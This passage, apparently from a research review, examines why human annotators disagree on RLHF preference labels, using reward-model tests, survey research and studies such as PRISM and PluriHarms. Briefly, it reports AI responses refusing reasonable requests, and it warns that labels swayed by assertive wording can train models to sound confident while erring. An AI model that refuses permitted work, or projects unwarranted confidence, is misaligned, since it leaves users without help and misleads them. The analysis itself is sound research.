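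MultiPref includes prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers, which probably explains why refusals matter more there. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than annotators' errors. They estimate that factors such as length, complexity and the interpretation of unclear prompts influence more than 75% of these disagreements.

### What reward models make of a divided pair

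Developers usually train reward models as if a dissenting label were a mistake. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of this by training Bradley–Terry models and measuring the probability each one gave that its higher-scored response would be preferred. For a model trained on MultiPref's majority votes, this probability averaged 78.6% when the annotators agreed and 79.8% when they were divided. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 75.1% and 72.2%. Training on every individual label lowered the probabilities overall, but they were still about as high on divided pairs (66.3% in MultiPref) as on agreed ones (66.9%).

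The model also gave a probability close to 79.8% to pairs on which nobody rejected the majority's choice, so its scores carry almost no information about whether people agree. The 79.8% alone would not be a problem, because a three-to-one split would justify 75%.

AI judges had a similar weakness. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). When annotators disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who had chosen a cautious policy would lose points for it, even though some annotators favoured that policy.

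Zhang and colleagues' model predicts a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single score. It estimates an average reward and a spread, which represents how much annotators' opinions vary. For a pair of responses, it treats each annotator's opinion as a draw from the distribution of differences between the two rewards. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

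For instance, response A might have an average lead of 1 in two different pairs. In the first pair, the lead has a standard deviation of 0.5 across annotators, so about 84% should prefer A and almost nobody should prefer B. In the second, the standard deviation is 2, so about 60% should prefer A and 23% should prefer B. A model that stores only the average lead cannot distinguish the two pairs.

To test whether the new models could find divided pairs, the researchers used AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The best Bradley–Terry models, using a small gap between the two responses' scores as the sign of a divided pair, scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. The best models that predicted distributions scored 0.615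 and 0.648, about 0.16 higher on each dataset. On MultiPref, this improvement came with no loss of accuracy in predicting which response people preferred. But a model with an AUROC of 0.615 still puts the two pairs in the wrong order almost 40% of the time.

### Is most disagreement really not error?

The list of causes is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it may seem, because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask the annotators. To check their consistency, three of the researchers assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. The test was strict, counting only identical sets of causes as a match, but even people who had developed the list together often explained the same disagreement differently.

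The list also has no category for annotators who misclicked or skimmed, since nobody could detect that by reading the responses. The "errors" are mistakes in the AI's output, which annotators may have missed or weighed differently. If an annotator had misclicked when comparing the two answers about necklaces, the researchers would probably still have attributed the disagreement to length.

They also did not apply the list to pairs on which annotators agreed. Many pairs of responses differ in length or format. If 38% of the agreed pairs differed in length as noticeably as the pairs in the table, length would not explain the disagreements.

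The number of divided pairs is also consistent with annotator error. If all four annotators prefer the same response but each independently picks the wrong one 10% of the time, they will all agree on about 66% of pairs (0.9⁴), and the other 34% will look divided. With an error rate of 20%, which would explain the results of the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 59% will look divided. That is well above the 39% that Zhang and colleagues found, although their definition leaves out some weak disagreements.

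If people match their own earlier choices 68% of the time, two people with identical preferences and the same error rate would also match each other 68% of the time. Agreement of 63–77% between people could therefore occur even if their lasting preferences were the same. However, the retest and agreement figures come from different tasks, and people may be much more consistent on one task than on another.

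When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This is some evidence that inconsistent annotators affect majority verdicts, though not all of the change is due to inconsistency, because removing people at random would also flip some narrow majorities. Still, a developer who preserves every dissenting label as a minority view will also preserve some unreliable answers.

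Strong disagreements between annotators support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion better than their list of causes does. In about 15% of the MultiPref pairs they used for testing (74 of 500), at least one annotator significantly preferred one response and at least one other annotator significantly preferred the other. Slips are a less likely explanation for these disagreements, because people tend to repeat strong preferences more often than weak ones.

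Disagreements between annotators were not concentrated in pairs whose two responses got similar scores from the Bradley–Terry reward models. They should have been if annotators shared the same preferences and differed only because close calls are error-prone. Jha likewise found that experts and workers disagreed about as often when the models that wrote the responses were far apart in quality as when they were closely matched. This evidence isn't decisive, because the reward models predicted only about two thirds of individual choices correctly and may have estimated the gaps badly, and because the summarisation researchers did agree more on easy comparisons.

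Annotators probably differ in what they want, especially in matters of style, but the studies don't establish that these differences explain most disagreements. To find out, researchers would need to have the same annotators rejudge the pairs they disagreed on and see whether each person made the same choice.

### What ten annotators reveal that one cannot

Most public datasets cannot support even the analysis that Zhang and colleagues did. Anthropic's early dataset and PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 models, both have only one annotator per prompt, so there is no way to tell whether another person would have agreed.

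Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, has much more overlap in what annotators judged. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes its 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators chose the best of four responses, then continued the conversation for one to three more turns. They wrote some of the opening prompts themselves, and the others came from a fixed set. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices.

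Ten annotators can show whether people are divided and by how much. Suppose a population is evenly split between two responses. Four annotators will all choose the same response 12.5% of the time, and the developer will wrongly conclude that people agree. Ten annotators will do so only 0.2% of the time. If four annotators split three to one, the population could easily be split evenly or nine to one. With ten annotators, the developer can usually tell these two populations apart.

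Overlap between annotators is more useful when each person judges many prompts. The median annotator made 67 comparisons in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM. If the same people keep choosing the shorter answer, or the more religious one, they probably have a lasting preference, because independent mistakes would not produce such a consistent pattern. However, tiredness or a shared misunderstanding of the instructions could also explain the pattern.

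How much annotators disagree also depends on the responses they can choose from. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all four responses are secular, both groups may choose the kindest, and the labels will look like a consensus. When the researchers had 21 models answer everyday prompts, on average only 15% of sets of four responses included one that leaned towards traditional values. When they asked a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. The Community Alignment dataset uses this method for three of the four opening responses, so it will probably show more disagreement than older datasets, even if its annotators are no more diverse.

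The same researchers surveyed 15,000 people across the five countries. Participants chose between responses written to reflect opposing values, such as tradition and secularism, and their average positions varied widely within each country. But each person answered only about 14 questions across the two main dimensions. With so few questions, even people choosing at random would have been scattered around the middle, so the spread probably exaggerates how much participants' values differ.

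### One criterion, several readings

Two people can keep disagreeing because they interpret the criterion differently, even if they share the same values. In the necklace example, one annotator might take "helpful" to mean "gives the user more to consider", while another takes it to mean "gets the user to a decision". Their labels would repeatedly conflict, as if one valued thoroughness and the other brevity, even if both would want the short answer for themselves. Each annotator's interpretation is an example of hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but is not recorded with it.

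People can agree that a quality matters and still disagree about which response is better. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked participants to rate the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89, with little variation. Whether an AI should reflect the participant's own values averaged 54, with much more variation. A high score for helpfulness doesn't show whether the participant had long or short answers in mind.

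One way to reduce disagreement is to divide a broad question into narrower ones. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators agreed 61.65% of the time when they judged responses on a single overall criterion, 69.00% when they judged only helpfulness, and 66.53% when they judged only safety. Under the single criterion, each annotator had to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety, so some of the disagreement was about that trade-off. About a third of the labels still conflicted on the narrower questions.

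Another remedy is to ask annotators about specific rules. Coyne contrasts Anthropic, which let its annotators decide what "helpful" meant, with a 2022 DeepMind project in which annotators judged whether responses broke rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". This leaves less room for interpretation, but the label then records whether the response broke a rule, not whether the annotator would have preferred it.

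Even experts given detailed instructions can rate the same responses differently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to mental health prompts on eight criteria, each with a five-point scale and written descriptions. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising and discussing their differences, but agreement was still poor. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Psychiatrists often regard anything under 0.40 as poor.

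Agreement was lowest on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", or how clearly a response conveyed the AI's limitations. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 96% of those that a colleague gave a 4. Interviews showed that the strict psychiatrist gave high marks only if the response explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

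Jafari and colleagues describe this as a conflict of values about the proper role of AI in mental health, which is partly right. The strict psychiatrist argued that an explicit reminder is essential because the AI cannot know a user's circumstances. But the two raters were also answering different questions. They would presumably have agreed on whether a given response contained the reminder. If the researchers had asked that first, and then whether the response needed one, the answers to the second question would have isolated the difference in values.

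People who disagree on ratings can still agree on preference labels. If one psychiatrist scores every response two points lower than a colleague, both will still prefer the same response in every pair. But the strict psychiatrist, who gave 92% of responses the same score, would have had little basis for choosing between most pairs on that criterion.

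## Do annotators hold a preference before they are asked?

The psychiatrists who disagreed about disclaimers each had a definite view and could defend it, but annotators often have to judge matters on which they may have no view. Someone comparing two answers about gold and silver necklaces has probably never wondered how long such an answer should be, yet the interface still requires a choice. Political scientists and psychologists encountered this problem decades before anyone trained a chatbot on human choices.

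### Opinions that appear when someone asks

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of Americans who had answered the same policy questions in three interviews, about two years apart. On a typical question, roughly 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had guessed at random.

Converse used the third interview to check whether people were gradually changing their minds. If they were, their answers in the second interview should have predicted those in the third better than their answers in the first did. Both predicted them equally well. Converse concluded that some people held firm opinions and most of the others answered more or less at random. This two-group model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, about whether government or private business should provide things like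 housing and electric power. Converse estimated that less than a fifth of the electorate had a real opinion on this issue.

Researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion a non-attitude. According to the survey research that Ghafouri and colleagues review, people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option. Some annotation interfaces allow a tie, but a tie normally means that two responses are equally good, so developers can't use it to identify annotators who had no view.

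Converse's figures are also consistent with everyone having a stable leaning but not always answering in line with it. If each person chooses the side they favour 77% of the time, about 65% of answers will match when people are asked twice (0.77² + 0.23²). Converse considered whether the questions were unreliable, and looked separately at people who had shown concern about an issue without prompting. Their answers to the standard question on that issue were much more stable. So the questions could capture a firm opinion where one existed, though this doesn't show that everyone else lacked an opinion.

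In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) assume that most people are in conflict with themselves about most political issues, and answer from whatever ideas are at the top of their heads. Suppose an annotator has four thoughts about criticism, three in favour of frankness and one in favour of tact. If they answer from a single thought drawn at random, they will choose the frank response 75% of the time. If they draw three times, with repeats allowed, and go with the majority, they will choose it 84% of the time. A question that mentions the writer's feelings will make tact more likely to come to mind, so a small change in wording can change the answer.

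In Converse's theory, an inconsistent answer may contain no information about the person, whereas in Zaller and Feldman's it is a small sample of the person's mixed feelings, so more samples would give a better picture. Some attitudes are harder to shift than others. Zaller later wrote that his book developing the second theory had neglected opinions that political leaders have little influence over, such as hatred of taxes.

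### Preferring one bet and paying more for the other

Psychologists found a kind of inconsistency that neither indifference nor carelessness could explain. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets are worth almost the same on average ($3.95 and $3.94). The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

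If both methods measure the same preference, people should ask more for the bet they chose. Across the six pairs that Lichtenstein and Slovic report, this is what happened:

| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Students contradicted themselves in 45.6% of cases, nearly always in the same direction. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to reproduce these results with a model in which each person has one true preference and makes random mistakes when choosing and when pricing. No error rates fit the results, because random mistakes would have produced far more contradictions in the opposite direction. The students were not indifferent either, since they reported equally strong preferences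 whether or not they later reversed them.

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people use information differently when pricing bets and when choosing between them. When naming a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, which inflates the price of the long shot. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the chance of winning matters more. One participant whose preference had reversed described choosing and pricing as "two different models".

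The effect persisted in a later version in which 14 students played the bets for money, after the experimenter had reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. Six reversed at every opportunity and five did so sometimes. The experimenter then interviewed these eleven and pointed out the inconsistency, and six changed an answer after a little persuasion. The experimenter showed the other five how their answers could lose them money. For example, someone who values the long shot at $8 and the safe bet at $4, but would rather play the safe bet, should be willing to buy the long shot for $8, swap it for the safe bet and sell that for $4, which leaves them $4 poorer. Three of the five then changed an answer, and two refused to change anything. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among the patrons of a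 Las Vegas casino, who presumably knew more about bets than the students did.

Theories of rational choice assume procedure invariance, meaning that equivalent ways of asking people for their preferences produce the same ranking of options. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) argues that people often construct preferences while answering instead of revealing ones they already had. He asks "in what sense" preferences exist if different methods produce different rankings.

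Annotators can't prefer one response to another before reading them, so they form every such preference on the spot. It matters what they base it on. An annotator who has always disliked padding may reject a long answer for that reason, and will probably do so again next month. If an annotator rejects it because the instructions happened to mention busy users, the preference is constructed in a more troublesome sense, because it depends on whatever the question makes salient.

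### Asking about AI behaviour in different ways

Developers rely on procedure invariance whenever they convert scores for single responses into comparisons, as researchers have done with HelpSteer2. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this assumption on answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model of the time. Annotators scored single responses from 1 to 7 and, in a separate task, said which of two responses was better or whether they were equal. The scores and the direct choices gave different results for 58% of 500 pairs. The rate was similar, at 59.4%, when OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks on about 42,000 pairs.

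The 58% inconsistency rate is not far below the 67% or so that random answers would produce with three possible results for each pair, but the way Bansal and colleagues counted inconsistency probably explains some of it. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were equal and the choice favoured one response, however slightly. Equal scores were probably common, since about 80% of responses scored above 4 and many of those got a 7. Ordinary disagreement may also have contributed. One annotator's choices matched the majority view of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half a point when just one side said "equal". To isolate the effect of the format, one would need to know how often the same people contradict themselves when they score twice or choose twice.

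Differences in what annotators paid attention to are better evidence that format has an effect. Bansal and colleagues found that annotators gave higher scores to responses with more information, but favoured accuracy when comparing two responses directly. This resembles the bets, where different features mattered in each task.

The format also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of several Alpaca answers. When people judged the results by choosing, the system trained on choices led plain Alpaca by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores led by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the order reversed, with leads of 4 and 5 points, although a one-point difference is too small to mean much by itself.

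Even when people agree on the goal, their choices depend on how they understand the question. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues had people compare short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. The vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Imagine that in one clip it drives four squares away from the goal and collects three coins, for a total of –1, and in another it drives four squares towards the goal, for a total of –4. The first clip has the higher total, but the second shows better decisions, because the vehicle in the first clip ends up eight moves further from the goal than the other and leads by only three points.

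Algorithms that learn from such comparisons have to assume which standard people used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to make people's choices fit the assumption. Showing people the relevant totals for each clip worked for both standards, and so did training them to apply a particular standard. But when people had to apply the training to a new task, it worked for only one of the two standards, perhaps because the work was too tiring. Rewording the question had a weaker effect, significant only for some standards in some settings.

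The researchers kept the points fixed throughout, so they changed only how people turned the goal into a choice. One could describe this as distorting people's preferences or as explaining what the question meant. The results may not carry over to ordinary chatbot labels, because the two standards differ only when a task takes several steps. They could matter more as developers train agents on long tasks.

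People's beliefs about the system they are judging also affect their labels. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), people compared 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. Both clips in each pair showed legal driving, but in one the car drove faster and left less room for error. Beforehand, one group watched the car overtake safely, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. People who saw the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who saw the safe overtaking (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A random person from the crash group would lean further towards caution than a random person from the safe-overtaking group about 65% of the time.

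Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no video. Of 259 participants, only 146 passed the quality checks. The researchers analysed 46 from each group and used just the answers that people gave with extreme confidence. The videos might have changed which answers people felt confident about, so the groups may have differed partly because the researchers compared different selections of answers.

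Such a shift doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's values are unstable. A person who wants to avoid accidents should favour a wide margin for a clumsy driver and may accept a narrower one for a skilled driver. But the label records only the choice, so a developer could mistake a belief about this car for a general preference for slow driving. Dandekar and colleagues simulated the effect of such beliefs using an agent that crosses a grid with dangerous squares and sometimes moves at random. When the agent moved at random half the time, labels based on the belief that it was faultless led to a worse average return (–8.45) than labels based on the correct error rate (–7.36). But when it moved at random 10% of the time, labels based on the belief that it was faultless gave the better result.

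### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues apply the older research to RLHF by sorting annotators' answers into four kinds, each with its own remedy. Their examples come from PRISM, where people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale:

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Example of one person's scores for the same reply | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 10, 50 and 100 for "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | Exclude the answer or give it less weight |
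| Constructed preference | A judgement formed from whatever stood out at the time | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's question | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, possibly not yet settled | 63 and 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | Train on it and represent disagreement |

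Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. They separated the first two by the content of the replies. They inferred that an annotator had no preference if they could not think of any reason to prefer a reply more on one day than on another. If they could think of two reasonable ways to judge it, they inferred that the annotator had switched between them. For instance, the neutral reply about Kanye West could seem balanced or evasive. These inferences rest on the researchers' own reading of the text, because nobody asked the annotators.

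### How inconsistent were PRISM's participants?

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where one person had scored nearly the same material twice. In 136 (19.9%) of the 683 pairs they found, the two scores differed by 15 points or more. They chose this threshold because it is close to one standard deviation of the changes in a person's scores.

The two prompts were identical in almost all of the 136 pairs, but the two replies were identical in only 65, and in 44 of those they also came from the same model. In the other 71 pairs, the annotator was judging two different replies, so an annotator who scored them differently may still have been consistent.

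The same problem may affect another of the paper's figures. Ghafouri and colleagues state that the typical annotator gave conflicting scores to 56.4% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with 19.9%. An appendix counts differently and finds 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% conflict. Most of these pairs probably compare different models' replies to one prompt, because PRISM's participants usually scored several such replies at the start of a conversation. Participants were supposed to give good and bad replies different scores.

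Ghafouri and colleagues sorted only the 44 strictest cases into their four kinds. In these cases, a person's scores for an identical reply differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes (57%), 14 as constructed preferences (32%), four as measurement artifacts (9%) and one as a genuine but unsettled preference (2%). These percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, because they cover only inconsistent scores and the paper does not report how often people scored an identical reply similarly. The cases may also come from fewer than 44 people, since one person's three scores for the greeting form three pairs.

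All 18 conflicts over greetings and other generic exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, as were seven of the eight over factual answers. Ghafouri and colleagues cite this strong link between content and category as evidence that their scheme is meaningful. But they had used the content to decide the category, so they were bound to find a link.

The distribution weakens one of their main claims, that annotators are most likely to lack preferences on the contested questions that matter most for alignment. None of the 18 conflicts over subjective, value-laden or creative content counted as a non-attitude. If the classification is right, the non-attitudes in this sample concern greetings and simple facts, and a developer could drop such items without losing much. Constructed preferences are the greater concern, and they made up 13 of those 18 conflicts.

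Even the greeting's varying scores have other possible explanations. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave PRISM's participants no guidelines about what makes a good response, so someone could give a greeting 100 because nothing was wrong with it and later 50 because nothing was special about it. The reply may also have come at different points in different conversations. Scores that vary for these reasons would still be a problem for a developer who uses them raw, but the remedy would be clearer instructions rather than discarding the person's answers. A person's score for one reply can also change without changing which of two replies they prefer.

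### Seven pairs of prompts

The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), contains harm ratings from 100 annotators in the United States. They rated prompts, not responses, from 0 to 100 for how harmful an accurate and helpful answer would be. The ratings are therefore not preference labels, though developers use similar judgements in safety training.

No annotator rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings and found seven pairs. Annotators' ratings of the two prompts differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases (35.7%), which the paper counts as inconsistent. But in four of the seven pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. In one of these four, one prompt asks how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and the other asks about teenagers aged 14 to 16. An appendix treats a gap of more than 15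 points in the expected direction as the correct answer for these four pairs, so the paper counts 106 of the 240 cases as inconsistent in one place and consistent in another.

The other three pairs are a fairer test, because the researchers judged their prompts to be equivalent. Ratings differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 cases (16.7%), but the rate varied from pair to pair:

| What both prompts ask about | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Cases differing by more than 30 points |
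|---|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Ghafouri and colleagues attribute these differences to wording. For the app, however, the average ratings are almost equal. Many people rated the two versions very differently, but about as much in one direction as in the other. Some people may have found the first wording more alarming and others the second. Or people's ratings may simply fluctuate, in which case the same wording shown twice would have produced similar gaps. We can't distinguish these explanations with this dataset because it has no exact repeats.

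The reactor prompts are better evidence, since the average fell by 14.9 points from one to the other, and one annotator went from 100 to 0. But the prompts may not be equivalent. The first asks for steps to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", and the second for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdowns. Both are dangerous, but the first sounds more like sabotage, while the second could come from a reckless operator who wants more electricity. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which should count as worse, and Ghafouri and colleagues say an independent check would strengthen the result.

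In the four pairs that were supposed to differ, annotators rated the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 31 of 392 cases (7.9%). One annotator gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. These ratings are easier to explain as a slip than as a reflection of the annotator's values. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains most of the inconsistency, since it persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. But people who pass such checks can still have lapses.

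The same paper also reports its own small survey, in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded prompts. The average ratings shifted by 17.7 points, and the change was statistically significant for one of the two pairs. Only two people (about 13%) changed any rating by 15 points or more. An average shift that large would require those two to have moved almost from one end of the scale to the other, so these figures are doubtful.

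### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

The paper's most striking result, the 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm that flipped after filtering, depends on how Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency. They did not use repeated questions. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how widely each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation they would expect if they drew the same number of that annotator's ratings at random:

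inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / expected variance of a random set

A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme does not help predict the person's ratings. Most annotators scored below 1 on average, so their judgements followed the themes to some extent. This is modest evidence that they had real views about harm.

A high ratio can also come from careful judgement, because prompts on one theme can vary widely in how dangerous they are. Five prompts about weapons, for example, might range from a question about museum pieces to a request for bomb instructions. An annotator who rates them 5, 30, 55, 80 and 100 is distinguishing between levels of danger but looks inconsistent, while one who rates all five 100 has a ratio of 0 and looks perfectly consistent.

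The example also suggests why the more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Annotators who think most prompts on a theme are very harmful will rate them near 100, the top of the scale, so those ratings cannot vary much. Dividing by each person's usual variation does not solve this if they also rate many harmless prompts near 0, because that makes their usual variation large. The measure itself could therefore produce at least some of the strong correlation (–0.65) that Ghafouri and colleagues found between the inconsistency ratio and the average harm rating. They conclude from this correlation that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness.

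To see how filtering affects verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators at random and took a majority vote, counting any rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% figure may combine the two, because these 28 changes would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts, while 17 would be only about 11%.

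Either figure shows that verdicts depend on who votes, but not which verdicts are right. The filter keeps people who give higher ratings, so it was likely to turn some verdicts from "harmless" to "harmful" even if both groups were equally thoughtful. A useful comparison would be to remove lenient annotators at random and see whether as many verdicts change. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model.

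The summary of an earlier version of the paper said that the assumption of genuine preferences "warrants systematic examination". The later summary says that annotators' answers "often do not" reflect genuine preferences. The evidence from PRISM and PluriHarms better supports the earlier, more cautious wording, because it shows that some people give very different scores to the same or similar material, but not how often or why.

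### Is a choice made 75% of the time a preference?

Someone could accept all the evidence of inconsistency and still defend the standard method. In a random-utility model, each option has a lasting appeal plus a random component that changes between occasions, and people choose the option with the higher total. The Bradley–Terry formula can be read this way. If an annotator chooses A over B 75% of the time, the formula puts A's lasting appeal 1.10 above B's. At 80%, the gap is 1.39. On this view, an annotator who sometimes picks B has a weak preference for A, which the model being trained should learn.

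Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences that vary because people weigh legitimate considerations differently. But they argue that a random-utility model treats two other kinds of variation the same way. One occurs when the annotator has no preference, so the variation is uninformative. The other depends on something the model should not learn, such as the wording of the question or the order of the responses.

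Annotators' lack of a prior view is a fairly weak objection to preference labels if those annotators choose at random. They will pick each response about half the time, and with enough labels the estimated gap between the responses will be close to zero. The developer wastes money and learns that neither response is better, which does little harm. It would do more harm if annotators without a view all fell back on the same habit, such as choosing the longer answer, because their labels would then look like a shared preference.

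The second case is more serious. Suppose one annotator prefers A 75% of the time whichever question the developer asks. Another prefers A 95% of the time when asked which response is "more helpful", but 55% of the time when asked which they would rather receive. If the developer uses both questions equally often, both annotators choose A 75% of the time overall. If the developer uses only the first question, as developers normally do, the second annotator appears to have a very strong preference. Collecting more labels would make the 95% estimate more precise but wouldn't show that it depends on the question.

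A random-utility model could include the wording as an extra factor, but only if the developer had varied it. To test the effect of wording, a developer could have the same people judge some pairs twice with the same wording and other, similar pairs with two different wordings. If answers match less often when the wording changes, the difference is due to the wording. If they match equally often, people's answers vary regardless of wording, and the random-utility model describes them reasonably well. Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms allows this comparison.

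Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a basic version of the repeat test would be cheap. If five annotators each judge 2,000 items at $0.50 an item, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The researchers recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which seems too few for judging individuals. If someone's true rate of repeating their choices were 68%, as in the three-day retest of chatbot answers, 20 repeats could easily give any figure from about 48% to 88%, so the developer could not reliably distinguish that person from someone choosing at random. The 500 repeats together would give the whole group's rate to within about four points. Testing a second wording would cost more, mainly because someone has to write versions that differ in wording but not in meaning, which can be difficult, as the reactor prompts show.

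## Which features of a response sway choices without being named?

The wording of a response can sway an annotator as easily as the wording of the question. Suppose two answers recommend a gold necklace for the same reasons, but one opens with "Gold is the right choice" and the other with "I'm not certain, but gold might suit her". If the annotator picks the first, the label doesn't show whether they liked the advice or the confidence. Most pairs of responses differ in length, layout, tone and content at once, so a developer who treats the labels as a measure of quality may be training a model to sound confident.

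Some influences come from outside the text. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a public site where the French government collects votes on chatbots' answers. The paper warns that a model's speed can influence votes, and that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully.

### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, an early experiment on this problem, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first looked at what overall scores capture. One group of online workers rated responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and another group checked the same responses for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's material lowered it much less.

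The researchers then varied the style of the responses. They gave the models a hidden instruction to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in "a cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Workers looked for errors without seeing the instruction, and were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 responses themselves. After leaving out refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common, they found:

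| Hidden instruction | Responses with factual errors, according to workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures come from only about 60 responses per instruction, too few to establish that assertive responses contain more errors. But nothing suggests that they contain fewer, so the assertive tone is the most likely reason workers reported fewer. Instructions to use simple or complex language made little difference to how many factual errors workers reported (5.1% and 4.4%).

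Responses rated as more assertive also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This is weaker evidence that assertiveness sways people, because the workers who rated it were asked how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and a good answer is usually more persuasive than a bad one, however it is phrased.

Asking narrower questions does not fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed workers some responses written for a different prompt. Workers rightly marked them as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, even though a mismatched prompt doesn't make a response less accurate. The workers probably formed a bad overall impression and let it affect their answers on specific points.

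### Changing one feature at a time

Later experiments suggest that people resist some of these features better than AI judges do. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Rewriting can introduce other changes, so they had the model rewrite each response again without the exaggeration and compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

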